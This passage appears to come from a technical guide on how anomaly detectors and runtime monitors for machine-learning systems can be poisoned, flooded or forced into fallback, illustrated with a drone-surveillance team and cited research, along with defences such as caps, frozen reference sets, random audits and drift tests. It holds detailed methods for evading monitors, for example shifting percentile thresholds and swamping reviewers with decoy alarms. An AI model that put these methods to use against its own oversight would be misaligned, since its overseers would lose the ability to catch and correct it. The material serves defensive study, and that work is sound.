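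A 15% share would be hard to obtain on a busy website but easy on a quiet one. When the attacker supplied all the new data, he had to add at most 35% of the number of requests in the detector's original training set, and some attacks required no added requests.

Other detectors also learn how normal data vary, which an opponent can corrupt too. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a research network with 12 nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic lay outside those directions. The simulated opponent controlled one node and wanted to flood a particular route later. In the week before the flood, the opponent added irregular amounts of junk traffic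 to that route, so that the detector learned to treat large variation there as normal.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the poisoned links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the opponent increased the traffic by only 5% a week over three weeks, the miss rate reached 50%. Using more principal components did not help.

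The limit for a running average does not apply here because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose normal values have a variance of 1, and 1% of the values lie ten standard deviations from the average, half on each side. These outliers add 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, roughly doubling it, but leave the average unchanged, so a team that checks only the average would miss them.

### Are neural detectors harder to poison?

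*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an early study of neural detectors in industrial control, had more encouraging results. It tested an autoencoder, a neural network that scores sensor readings by how badly it reconstructs them. The operators regularly retrained it on new readings that had raised no alarm. A simulated attacker who controlled sensors tried to poison this training with false readings that moved gradually towards the planned attack. This worked on simple artificial signals when the planned change was small. On recorded data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, poisoning failed to hide any of the ten attacks tested.

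Such detectors examine overlapping stretches of time, which makes the opponent's task harder because each false reading has to look plausible in every stretch that contains it.

Later results weaken the conclusion that neural detectors are safe. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reports that the same two approaches to poisoning were effective on both real industrial data and artificial signals. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated chemical plant and identified a further obstacle for attackers, which is that a control system reacts to false readings. If a sensor falsely reports a low water level, for example, the controller may open a valve, and other sensors' readings of the resulting flow can reveal the deception. This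 protects a system only where other sensors measure the effects. No comparable reaction occurs when someone places a strange object in front of a drone's camera.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on the SWaT data. They mixed recorded attacks into the supposedly normal training data, as might happen if someone mislabelled an archive. The added attacks amounted to between 1% and 10% of the original training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Results for six of the detectors were:

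| Detector | What it compares an input with | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How densely its 20 nearest neighbours are packed | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-nearest training point | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
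| PCA | The main directions of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | Random divisions of the data | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Robust covariance | The average and spread, after trimming outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

The detectors that performed best on clean data were among the most fragile. Adding randomly chosen attacks equal to 1% of the training data cut the recurrent autoencoder's F1 score to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's to about 0.34. The nearest-neighbour detector is vulnerable to a share that would hardly move a running average because it compares each input with only a handful of training points. If five recorded attacks in the training data closely resemble a new attack, they are enough to make the new one look normal, however many legitimate points there are elsewhere. The test may exaggerate this effect because readings taken seconds apart could be in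 both the training and test data.

PCA's small loss is compatible with the sixfold increase in misses on the Abilene network, because Ozbek and colleagues added existing attacks without tailoring them to the detector, while Rubinstein and colleagues varied the traffic on the exact route their attacker planned to target. The small loss therefore shows that PCA tolerates careless data handling, but it is weak evidence about deliberate poisoning. Isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks to begin with.

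Adding more poisoned training files does not always help the attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, studies a malware classifier paired with a second program that sends the 500 most unusual files to human analysts. Like the drone team's opponent, the attacker has to get past both programs. He adds a hidden pattern to harmless files and submits them for training, so that the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. Then he puts the same pattern in his malware.

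When the second program was CADE, which uses an autoencoder, adding more poisoned files could lower the attacker's overall success. To rebuild the poisoned files accurately, CADE has to represent them differently from one another. As the space near the centre of the harmless files fills up, it places files with the pattern farther out, where they look unusual. But Yang and colleagues found this effect in particular settings, and an attacker can build a substitute model to look for a number that works better, so a defender can't rely on the attacker using too many poisoned files.

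### Shifting a percentile threshold

Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold on clean, labelled data. The drone team cannot do this in normal operation because it calibrates on images that may contain the opponent's objects. The opponent can therefore attack the threshold directly, without altering the rest of the monitor.

In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) describe this attack on a detector that learns from many customers' computers. Each computer counts how often one program starts another. A central server adds up the counts and gives each pair of programs a score, which is low if one rarely starts the other. The thresholds are percentiles of all the scores, such as the lowest 1% or 0.1%.

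An opponent who controls one computer can report his planned event many times, so that it no longer looks rare. He can also work indirectly, by reporting many other rare events unrelated to his plan. These fill the lowest percentiles and push the thresholds down. His planned event keeps roughly the same score but ranks as less unusual, because so many other events now score even lower. In one example, the direct method took 1,630 false records and the indirect method took 60,862, but searching the training data for the planned event would not reveal the indirect method.

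The drone team's image monitor has the same weakness. Its threshold is the tenth highest of 999 calibration scores. If the opponent gets nine images with extremely high scores into the calibration set, the threshold becomes the highest score from the other images. Only about one normal image in 1,000 then exceeds it, and the monitor misses more anomalies. If he gets ten in, the threshold is one of his scores, and he can make it as high as his objects allow.

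The opponent's objects appear in 1% of images, so about ten of the 999 randomly selected images will contain one. The chance of ten or more is about 54%. The same 1% share would move the average of the baseline by only 0.01 radii. In general, the opponent can control a percentile threshold once his share of the calibration data reaches the false-alarm rate the threshold is meant to allow.

A stricter limit on false alarms makes this easier. To make its claim with 95% confidence, the team needed the 995th score, the fifth highest. The opponent then needs only five images, and he has a 97% chance of getting them. A larger calibration set does not help, because the number of the opponent's images grows with it.

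The attacker can also use harmless objects that reviewers identify correctly. For example, large patterned tarpaulins in a field may get high anomaly scores and raise alarms. The reviewers find nothing dangerous, so they mark the images as normal, and the images enter the next calibration set.

Excluding every image that raised an alarm when recalibrating the threshold increases the false-alarm rate with each rebuild, even without an opponent. If the monitor flags the top 1% of normal images and the team leaves them out, the next threshold cuts off the top 1% of the remaining 99%, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1.99%. After twelve monthly rebuilds it is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, which is more than 1,200 false alarms a day. The calibration set therefore has to include genuine false alarms, and someone must distinguish them from staged ones.

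### Limiting the opponent's share

The most direct defence is to cap how much any one source can contribute. For a running average, this lowers ν and therefore the limit ν/(1 − ν). For a percentile threshold, it can keep the opponent's share below the false-alarm rate. The drone team could limit each square kilometre to two of its 999 calibration images. The opponent would then have to place objects in at least five squares to control the tenth-highest score.

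A cap on each source's share of the data works only if the opponent cannot add more sources. Twenty hijacked computers that each stay within a 1% cap can together supply 20% of the data. Marchal and colleagues also warn against giving every computer equal weight where honest computers differ a lot. This reduces the influence of large honest contributors, which can make poisoning easier to carry out and harder to notice.

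The cap makes the monitor slower to adapt to changes in one place. If a refugee camp of several thousand tents appears in one square and accounts for 5% of all images, it still supplies only two calibration images, so the monitor may keep raising alarms on the camp for months. The capped set is also no longer a random sample of the images in use, so the formal guarantee on false alarms doesn't strictly apply.

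### Delaying updates and stopping them

Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from them. This gives the team time to measure the false-alarm rate and inspect the data. By itself, the delay affects only how soon the opponent reaches the limit ν/(1 − ν), not the limit itself. A larger window also slows the opponent, because each input moves the average by only 1/n radii.

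Both measures also slow adaptation to genuine changes in conditions. If snow causes 580 false alarms a day and the team waits 30 days to update the threshold, its reviewers will face about 17,400 false alarms.

A false-alarm guard stops learning and restores an earlier, safe baseline when the monitor rejects too many normal inputs. This deals with the optimistic assumption behind the limit for a running average, because a displaced detector starts to reject honest data. If the guard allows a false-alarm rate of at most α, Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement is at most

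(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With the opponent's share at 1%, this limit is about 0.02 radii for α = 1% and 0.06 for α = 5%. A stricter guard therefore gives a tighter limit, but it also stops learning more often. When snow raises the false-alarm rate to 5.8%, even a guard set at 5% prevents the monitor from learning what snow looks like. The opponent may also trigger the guard on purpose.

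A guard that checks only for too many false alarms misses an attack that raises the threshold, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. If the drone team normally gets about 100 false alarms a day and gets 10 after a rebuild, the team should investigate that drop too.

### Robust statistics

Robust statistics, such as the median, limit the influence of extreme values. If the opponent controls a share ν of the data and puts all his values on one side, the median moves only to the 0.5/(1 − ν) quantile of the honest data. For normally distributed data, a share of 1% moves it by about 0.01 standard deviations and a share of 20% by about 0.32, however extreme his values are. The limit disappears when his share reaches one half. An ordinary average has no such limit unless the detector first rejects distant inputs.

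A median can protect the centre of the baseline, but the threshold depends on the highest 1% of scores. Trimming that 1% would remove genuine but unusual images along with the staged ones, and cause the same growth in false alarms as excluding every image that raised an alarm.

Medians and trimmed averages make a detector perform much worse when honest sources differ. Suppose 40% of computers regularly run an accounting program. The median count across all computers is zero, so a detector that uses medians treats the program as unknown and raises alarms on it. Marchal and colleagues found that medians and trimmed averages dramatically degraded their shared detector for this kind of reason. An attacker could also defeat both methods by spreading an attack over a few computers, because only a few computers report any given rare event.

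They obtained better results by checking each computer's whole contribution before adding it to the shared data. Their program learned what honest contributions look like from 18 features, such as the proportion of very rare events, and discarded contributions that did not fit. In their tests, it beat the other methods at stopping poisoning and preserving the detector's usefulness. But they had designed the features with their own attacks in mind, so an adaptive attack might be more effective. The method can also discard the contribution of an honest customer who has just installed unusual software, in which case the shared detector is not trained on that change.

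Methods with "robust" in their names aren't necessarily more robust either. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, the F1 score fell by 0.13 for the robust covariance detector and by 0.05 for ordinary PCA.

### Keeping a frozen reference set

If the team collects a baseline before the opponent can interfere and never changes it, the opponent supplies none of its data and cannot move it. But the monitor also cannot adapt to normal changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed, in which normal drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. A drone monitor with a baseline fixed in summer would have similar trouble in winter.

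The team can instead test each new version of the monitor on the frozen set, which contains normal images and known anomalies, including photographs of the opponent's panels. If the old version caught 80 of 100 stored anomalies and the new one catches 60, the team keeps the old version until it knows why detection fell.

Each new version should be compared with the frozen reference set as well as with the previous version. An opponent who raises a measured quantity by 5% a week never exceeds a limit of 10% a week, but by the second week the quantity is more than 10% above its original value. Trends that no opponent caused will also eventually exceed a limit measured from the original value, and someone then has to decide whether to accept the change and create a new reference set.

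For a new condition such as snow, the team has to build that reference from images the opponent may already have influenced. With the minimum of 99 normal scores, the threshold is the highest score, so the opponent can control it with one staged image. The team can reduce this risk with little effort by sending someone to check only the few highest-scoring scenes on the ground, since the other scores hardly affect the threshold. However, an inspector who finds a patterned tarpaulin over a haystack can confirm that it is harmless but not why the farmer put it there.

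## Flooding the alarms and forcing the fallback

An opponent can hide a truck from the drone team, even if the monitor flags it, by setting off so many other alarms that nobody has time to look at that one. He only needs objects that reliably look strange, such as patterned tarpaulins. He can also set off alarms to trigger a protective response that helps him, such as a drone turning back before it reaches his convoy.

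### More alarms than the team can review

On an ordinary day, the improved monitor raises about 109 alarms, 9 of them on real anomalies, and the team reviews them all. Suppose an opponent causes 300 more. The team now has 409 alarms and time for 150. If it picks them at random, it finds on average

9 × 150/409 ≈ 3.3

of the 9 anomalies that the monitor detected. A test of the monitor alone would still show that it catches 90% of anomalies, but the monitor and the reviewers together catch only a third.

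With only the 100 extra alarms a day that the team's adversary model allows, the team finds about 6.5 of the 9.

Reviewing alarms in order of arrival can be worse than choosing at random, because an opponent can fill the queue in the morning and move trucks in the afternoon. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) show in *Where the Numbers Come From* that a full queue can hide an attack even without a deliberate flood. They replayed the scores of an attack detector for computer activity records, with a rolling limit of ten alerts. Four of the detector's five trained copies had flagged one real attack, but the limit discarded both alerts about it because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered both. They call this a counterexample, not a general failure rate. In another test, a limit of ten kept both attacks and a limit of five lost both.

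Deliberate flooding dates back to at least March 2001, when the FBI warned about Stick, a program that was not yet public (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013, *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*). Stick and a similar tool, Snot, used the published detection rules of the intrusion detector Snort to generate traffic that would trigger its alerts. Such a flood can fill the detector's storage, make it lose alerts or stop working, or leave the analyst unable to tell real attacks from false ones. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, describe such flooding as an attack on human attention, in which many feints hide a few real attacks. Decoys can use up weapons in a similar way, as the wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine reportedly did.

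### What alarm load does to reviewers

The figure of 3.3 is correct only if reviewers judge every alarm as well as they would on a quiet day. If tired reviewers also dismissed a fifth of the real anomalies they looked at, the team would find only 2.6.

Computer security has the most figures on alarm load, but many come from surveys. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells security products. Security teams in the survey reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and considered 83% false. Vectra AI has an interest in high numbers, but the results suggest that a backlog as large as the drone team's, where 63% of alarms go unreviewed, can arise without a deliberate flood. The paper also cites hospital research in which intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day,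 and other research in which frequent false alarms measurably slowed responses to real events.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. The drone team would have the same problem with a wedding procession that correctly triggered an alert but was harmless.

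*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and how much accuracy falls over a work shift. This survey of 119 publications identifies resistance to attack as a persistent gap in alert-screening research. A method that helps analysts with ordinary overload may therefore fail when an opponent designs the alerts.

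### Raising the threshold to cope

Overloaded analysts often ignore alerts, disable detection rules or pass alerts to colleagues, according to research cited in *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026). The drone team might raise its threshold instead. Suppose a higher threshold still catches 6 of the 10 daily anomalies and reduces ordinary false alarms to 20. An extreme threshold, above the scores of the opponent's objects, catches 1 anomaly and raises 1 false alarm. On average, the team then finds:

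| Response to the flood | Anomalies found, 100 extra alarms | Anomalies found, 300 extra alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold and review 150 alarms at random | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Use the higher threshold, which the opponent's objects still exceed | 6 | 2.8 |
| Use the extreme threshold | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold makes things worse in every case, because it removes real anomalies before it removes objects chosen for their high scores. It would work if those objects scored just above the old threshold, since the team would have 26 alarms and find 6 anomalies however many objects there were. But this opponent has a copy of the monitor and can choose objects that score higher.

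The same mistake can go unnoticed when software sets the threshold automatically. Suppose it sets each day's threshold at the level that would have produced 150 alarms the day before. If 300 images of strange objects had the highest scores on Monday, Tuesday's threshold lies among those scores, above nearly all real anomalies. The opponent can remove his objects on Monday night and move his trucks on Tuesday, when the monitor will raise unusually few alarms. With only 100 such images, the 150 alarms would include 50 others, perhaps 43 false and 7 real, so the damage would be much smaller. The team can limit the damage further by setting a maximum threshold that the software may not exceed without a person's approval.

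Changes made to cope with noise also tend to outlast it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of revisions to a public collection of rules for detecting computer attacks. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years, and exclusions lasted about as long when no other rule covered the same type of attack. Exclusions probably last because people review a rule when it raises alarms, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would prompt a review.

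These exclusions are written rules rather than numerical thresholds, and only one researcher checked the automatic method that identified them. But the drone team could easily make the same mistake. After a week of alarms about tarpaulins, it might set the monitor to ignore them, and the opponent could then park his trucks underneath. Of the exclusions that name a file path, 64.1% were similarly easy to exploit, because an attacker without special privileges could match them by choosing a suitable file name. If every exclusion and every raised threshold had an expiry date, the team would have to reconsider them.

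### Triggering the protective response

A fallback, the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it does not trust a component, gives the opponent another target. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked classifiers that answer only when a verifier can certify the answer and otherwise hand over to a fallback. They added altered images, equal to 1% of the training data, so that a small white square in a picture later made certification fail. This reduced the share of certified answers by up to 95 percentage points, while results on ordinary images hardly changed. In one of their scenarios, stickers on traffic signs force a self-driving car to hand control to its driver. In another, an app store's human reviewers receive more programs than they can check.

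Lorenz and colleagues describe the consequences with two formulas. If the system uses its fallback in a share a of cases, its average usefulness and cost are

u = (1 − a)u_model + a × u_fallback

c = c_model + a × c_fallback.

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. Suppose the drone team's model takes 1 unit of time per image and a human review takes 1,000. The flood of 300 alarms raises the share of images that need review from 1.09% to 4.09%, which increases the average time per image from about 12 units to 42.

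Average usefulness can hide the damage. Suppose a complete flight is worth 1, and a flight that turns back when the drone detects false satellite signals is worth 0.2. If the opponent makes 5% of flights turn back, the average falls only to 0.96. But he will choose the flights that would have passed over his convoy, and the value of each of those falls from 1 to 0.2.

He also doesn't need a hidden trigger or altered training data. He had to keep his false signals weak for hours to shift the drone's measured position unnoticed, but he can make them obvious when he wants to send it home. A more sensitive position monitor detects the slow attack sooner but makes this crude one easier. A more accurate detector doesn't solve the problem either, because the drone really is receiving false signals and the alarm is correct. A fallback that lets the mission continue does help. If the drone can navigate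 by recognising landmarks, it still photographs the convoy.

### Freezing a monitor in an outdated state

Another protective response is the false-alarm guard, which stops learning and restores an earlier baseline when false alarms exceed a limit. Kloft and Laskov treat a poisoning attack as having failed once the guard acts. This is reasonable if the opponent wants to move the baseline, but he may want it to stay where it is.

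Suppose the guard allows false alarms on up to 2% of images and counts every alarm as false unless a reviewer confirms it. In early winter, snow appears in 15% of images. With the false-alarm rates used earlier, 8.2% for snow and 0.2% for other images, the monitor raises about 140 false alarms a day, or 1.4%. This is below the limit, so the monitor can keep learning what snow looks like. If the opponent then puts harmless objects into 100 images a day, the rate rises to 2.4%, and the guard restores the autumn baseline and stops the learning.

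When snow reaches 30% of images, the autumn baseline alone causes a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, which is enough for the guard to keep the monitor frozen even if the opponent removes his objects. By the time snow appears in 70% of images, the team gets about 580 false alarms a day even without those objects. If it reviews 150 alarms at random, it finds on average 2.3 of the 9 detected anomalies.

The guard should stop automatic learning, but the old baseline should not stay in place indefinitely. Once learning stops, the team could take a random sample of recent images, check the unusual ones on the ground, and decide by a fixed date whether to approve a new baseline.

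### Defences against overload

To handle 409 alarms, the team would have to hire enough reviewers to nearly triple its present capacity, and the opponent could then buy more tarpaulins. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) proposes forecasting surges in alerts so that a security centre knows when it may need more analysts. Forecasts could help the team prepare for snow, but an opponent can choose a day when nobody expects a surge.

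Grouping alarms by place is more promising. If the 300 extra alarms come from 20 sites that the drones photograph repeatedly, the team can treat each site as one item, leaving 129 items to review, which is within its capacity. The opponent can respond by using 300 sites, but this takes more effort, and the team could add a limit on sites to its adversary model. He can also park a truck among the tarpaulins and hope that the reviewers dismiss the whole group after one look. The reviewers should therefore open several images from each group, including some chosen at random.

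Grouping worked well in an early test on network traffic. After the first ten alerts of a particular type, Tedesco and Aickelin let through at most one a second. This reduced a recorded flood of 300,299 alerts to just over a hundred. Their detector discarded the rest, which could include a real attack of the same type. They therefore also suggested storing one example of each repeated alert, with a count and the times. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) instead uses a model of how attacks unfold to decide which alerts the limit must not discard.

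Separate review budgets for each district keep a flood of alarms in one from using up the reviews for the others. Suppose the province has 30 districts with equal numbers of ordinary alarms, and the opponent floods three of them. The team can review all 98 alarms from the other 27 and has 52 reviews left for the 311 alarms in the flooded three. The team then finds more than 8 of the 9 detected anomalies if they are spread evenly across the districts. But an alarm in a flooded district has only a 17% chance of review, compared with 37% when the team chooses from all alarms at random, so the opponent will put his trucks there. A jump to nearly 30 times the usual number of alarms is therefore itself a reason to look more closely at a district, for example by sending a patrol.

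Ranking alerts before review works well when nobody is flooding the system. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) combined five signs of risk: the severity of the alert, how many alerts and how many different types occurred close together on the same computer, how rare the type was, and how irregularly it occurred. One of the eight datasets contained 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 when ranking by severity alone.

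The drone team's figures suggest that flooding analysts with high-scoring alerts works better when alerts are ranked. If 300 of the opponent's images have the highest scores, ranking by score fills all 150 places with them and the team finds no anomalies, whereas a random choice finds 3.3. Uetz and colleagues concede that attackers could distract analysts with unrelated high-risk alerts, but argue that this works equally well without ranking. Their method also gives an alert more weight when many others occur close to it, as happens in a flood, and they did not test it under those conditions.

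A random audit limits this weakness. Suppose the team reviews the top 120 alarms and picks another 30 at random from the remaining 289. Even if the opponent's images fill all the top places, the audit finds about one real anomaly a day. It has about a 95% chance of finding at least one within three days, so the team would soon learn that its ranking was failing. If a rule can also raise the threshold, the audit has to include images below it, because these no longer trigger alarms.

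### Testing the whole system under a flood

To test these defences, the team should cause alarms at the full rate that the adversary model allows and count the vehicles that nobody has identified by the end of the day. The real reviewers should take part without knowing which images belong to the test. The team should try objects with very high scores and objects just above the threshold, both at a few sites and at many.

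Suppose 100 treated vehicles pass through the system on quiet days. The detector marks 58, another 30 only raise an alarm, and 12 pass with neither a mark nor an alarm. Those 12 are within the limit of 13 for the team's claim about the opponent. With 100 extra alarms a day and random review, about 28% of alarms go unreviewed, so 8 or 9 of the 30 vehicles that only raised an alarm are also missed. That brings the total to about 20, which exceeds the limit. The team's claim currently counts only vehicles that pass "without an alarm", so it leaves out these additional misses. It should count every vehicle that nobody identifies in time.

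The test should also measure how often reviewers look at a real anomaly and dismiss it. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a suitable experiment from computer security. It randomly assigned 51 people to sets of 50 alerts, of which either 50% or 86% were false, and asked them to classify each one. The drone team would need a higher share of false alerts, since about 92% of its alarms are false on an ordinary day and 98% in the flood of 300. The team should also set a time limit, which that experiment did not have.

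The test has to run for several days, because thresholds, exclusions and learning may change only after the flood begins. Testers should continue to send treated vehicles after the flood ends and record how long the system takes to catch as many of them as it did before the flood.

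## Monitoring in use and falling back

The drone team's tests describe the system as it was when it was tested. A runtime monitor checks during use whether the team can still rely on a component. The anomaly monitor and other monitors each do part of this checking. The system also needs a safe fallback for when a check fails.

### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor checks whether the stated operating conditions hold. A drone can compare its height, its camera tilt and the angle of the sun with the limits in the team's table before the detector processes an image. This monitor is a short list of rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a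 satellite-navigation signal. The engineers proved that the code correctly followed the monitors' rules, but this does not show that the rules were the right ones. They also used randomised tests to check that the code would not crash or take too much time or memory.

A second monitor can compare each input with the training data, as the anomaly monitor does. A third can examine what the model computes for warning signs such as low confidence or an implausible result. A car that spans 25 pixels from 600 m should span about 75 from 200 m, so a "car" that spans 300 pixels from 200 m is probably something else.

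Some changes are visible only across many inputs. One image of a snowy field may be unremarkable, but 7,000 in a day mean that conditions have changed.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares monitors of the first three kinds on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or marked a false one.

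The conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a normal landing approach. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. The feature monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and flagged values outside it. The last column of the table follows from the other figures:

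| Monitors | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and unflagged | Right but flagged | Share wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors flagged almost half of the errors, and the researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the feature monitor clearly beat random rejection, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of images. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, and they consider the loss of usable images too high for safety-critical use. The conditions monitor still has a purpose because no claim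 covers images from outside the operating conditions, even those the network gets right.

The researchers then degraded the images artificially. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image monitor flagged every image. Under a medium "frosted" blur, probably the closest test to an iced lens, the network was wrong on 39%. The image monitor flagged only 19% of the blurred images, about the same share as in the undegraded set. On 33% of the blurred images, the network was wrong and the monitor raised no flag. The drone team therefore can't assume that a monitor of basic image properties will detect ice.

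### Testing a batch of images for drift

Correct answers are often unavailable during use, so teams use drift as a substitute for measured accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of statistical tests for this purpose.

During development, the team stores a distribution F(x) for each feature and class, which gives the share of training values at or below x. During use, the program collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by the class that the classifier assigns, and calculates the same distribution, G(x), for each group. It then measures the distance between the two. One such distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the curves:

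D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

If 30% of the training images but 70% of those in the buffer are brighter than a certain level, D is at least 0.4. The system keeps using the classifier while D is below a chosen threshold. It collects more data if D is slightly above the threshold, and takes another action, such as calling an operator, if D is well above it.

The buffer must be large enough to distinguish drift from chance. With n independent images and a large training set, D exceeds about 1.36/√n by chance 5% of the time. That limit is 0.14 for 100 images and 0.04 for 1,000. The drone team receives about seven images a minute, so a buffer of 100 fills in 14 minutes and one of 1,000 in 2.4 hours. Neighbouring images resemble each other and so aren't independent, which means the team would need more images to reach the same limits.

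Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, suggest calculating the buffer size from the smallest difference that the test must detect. They base the initial threshold on the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. In their preliminary results, misclassified inputs lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. But a threshold based on known errors may not suit a new kind of error. Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, still describe threshold tuning as a challenge. They also note that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. The citation indicates professional interest in the method but is not evidence that a particular threshold works.

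A drift test detects snow much better than it detects an opponent. An opponent who alters a share q of the images can move G(x) by at most q at any point. The drone team's opponent can place objects in 1% of images, so he can add at most 0.01 to D. The team would need about 18,500 images, nearly two days' worth, to bring the chance limit down to 0.01, and by then snow or sunshine will usually have moved D by more than the opponent could. The team therefore needs checks on individual images to find his vehicles.

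### Updating failure estimates during use

If people label some images during use, the team can estimate the failure rate directly. CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that divides the operating conditions into situations, updates a separate estimate for each situation as labels arrive. With its usual settings, s successes and f failures give an estimated success rate of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

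A road-scene detector found 5 of 22 people in foggy images taken at dawn or dusk, so its estimated detection rate in those conditions is 6/24, or 25%. Over all conditions, it found 65% of people. The developers could collect more foggy images, or exclude fog from the operating conditions until they had.

The system often doesn't know for certain which situation it is in. CUBICS then divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the drone team's weather data give an 80% chance of bare ground and a 20% chance of snow, one missed vehicle adds 0.8 to the failures for bare ground and 0.2 to those for snow.

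Wrong weather data can distort the estimated detection rate for a rare condition. In clear daytime images, the road-scene detector found 65% of 4,242 people. If the system wrongly recorded 22 of those results as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated rate for that condition would rise from 25% to about 44%.

CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose the drone team has labelled 10,000 vehicles over bare ground and the detector missed 500, or 5%. Then a change in the camera raises the true miss rate to 20%. After another 1,000 labelled vehicles, the estimate is only about 6.4%. The team would see the change sooner if it also calculated the rate for the latest 1,000 alone.

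The labelled images have to be a random sample. If reviewers label only images that raised alarms, the estimate applies only to those images. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot detect conditions nobody anticipated, including hostile ones.

### When the monitor misses the same errors

A team may be tempted to multiply a component's error rate by its monitor's general miss rate. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of images and the monitor misses 10% of errors, the share that is wrong and unflagged is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. For the drone team, that would be 50 images a day. The correct formula is

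P(wrong and unflagged) = P(wrong) × P(unflagged, given that the classifier is wrong).

The last probability can be much higher than the monitor's miss rate in a separate test. Suppose the classifier and the monitor both rely on the same features, and those features don't distinguish a snow-covered car from a mound of gravel. The classifier then misses the car, and the monitor doesn't flag the image. If the monitor misses 60% of the classifier's errors for such reasons, the share of images that are both misclassified and unflagged is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, which is 300 images a day instead of 50.

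In the runway experiment, heavy noise raised the share of images on which the network was wrong from 20% to 82%, but the share flagged by the feature monitor rose only from 11% to 13%. The feature monitor missed 94% of the network's errors. The image monitor, which did not use the network's features, flagged every noisy image. The experiment did not show that the feature monitor missed errors because it shared the network's features, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a feature monitor alone.

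To measure the dependence, the team has to run the detector and the monitor on the same labelled images and count the results in four groups:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Detector right | 19 | 1,881 |

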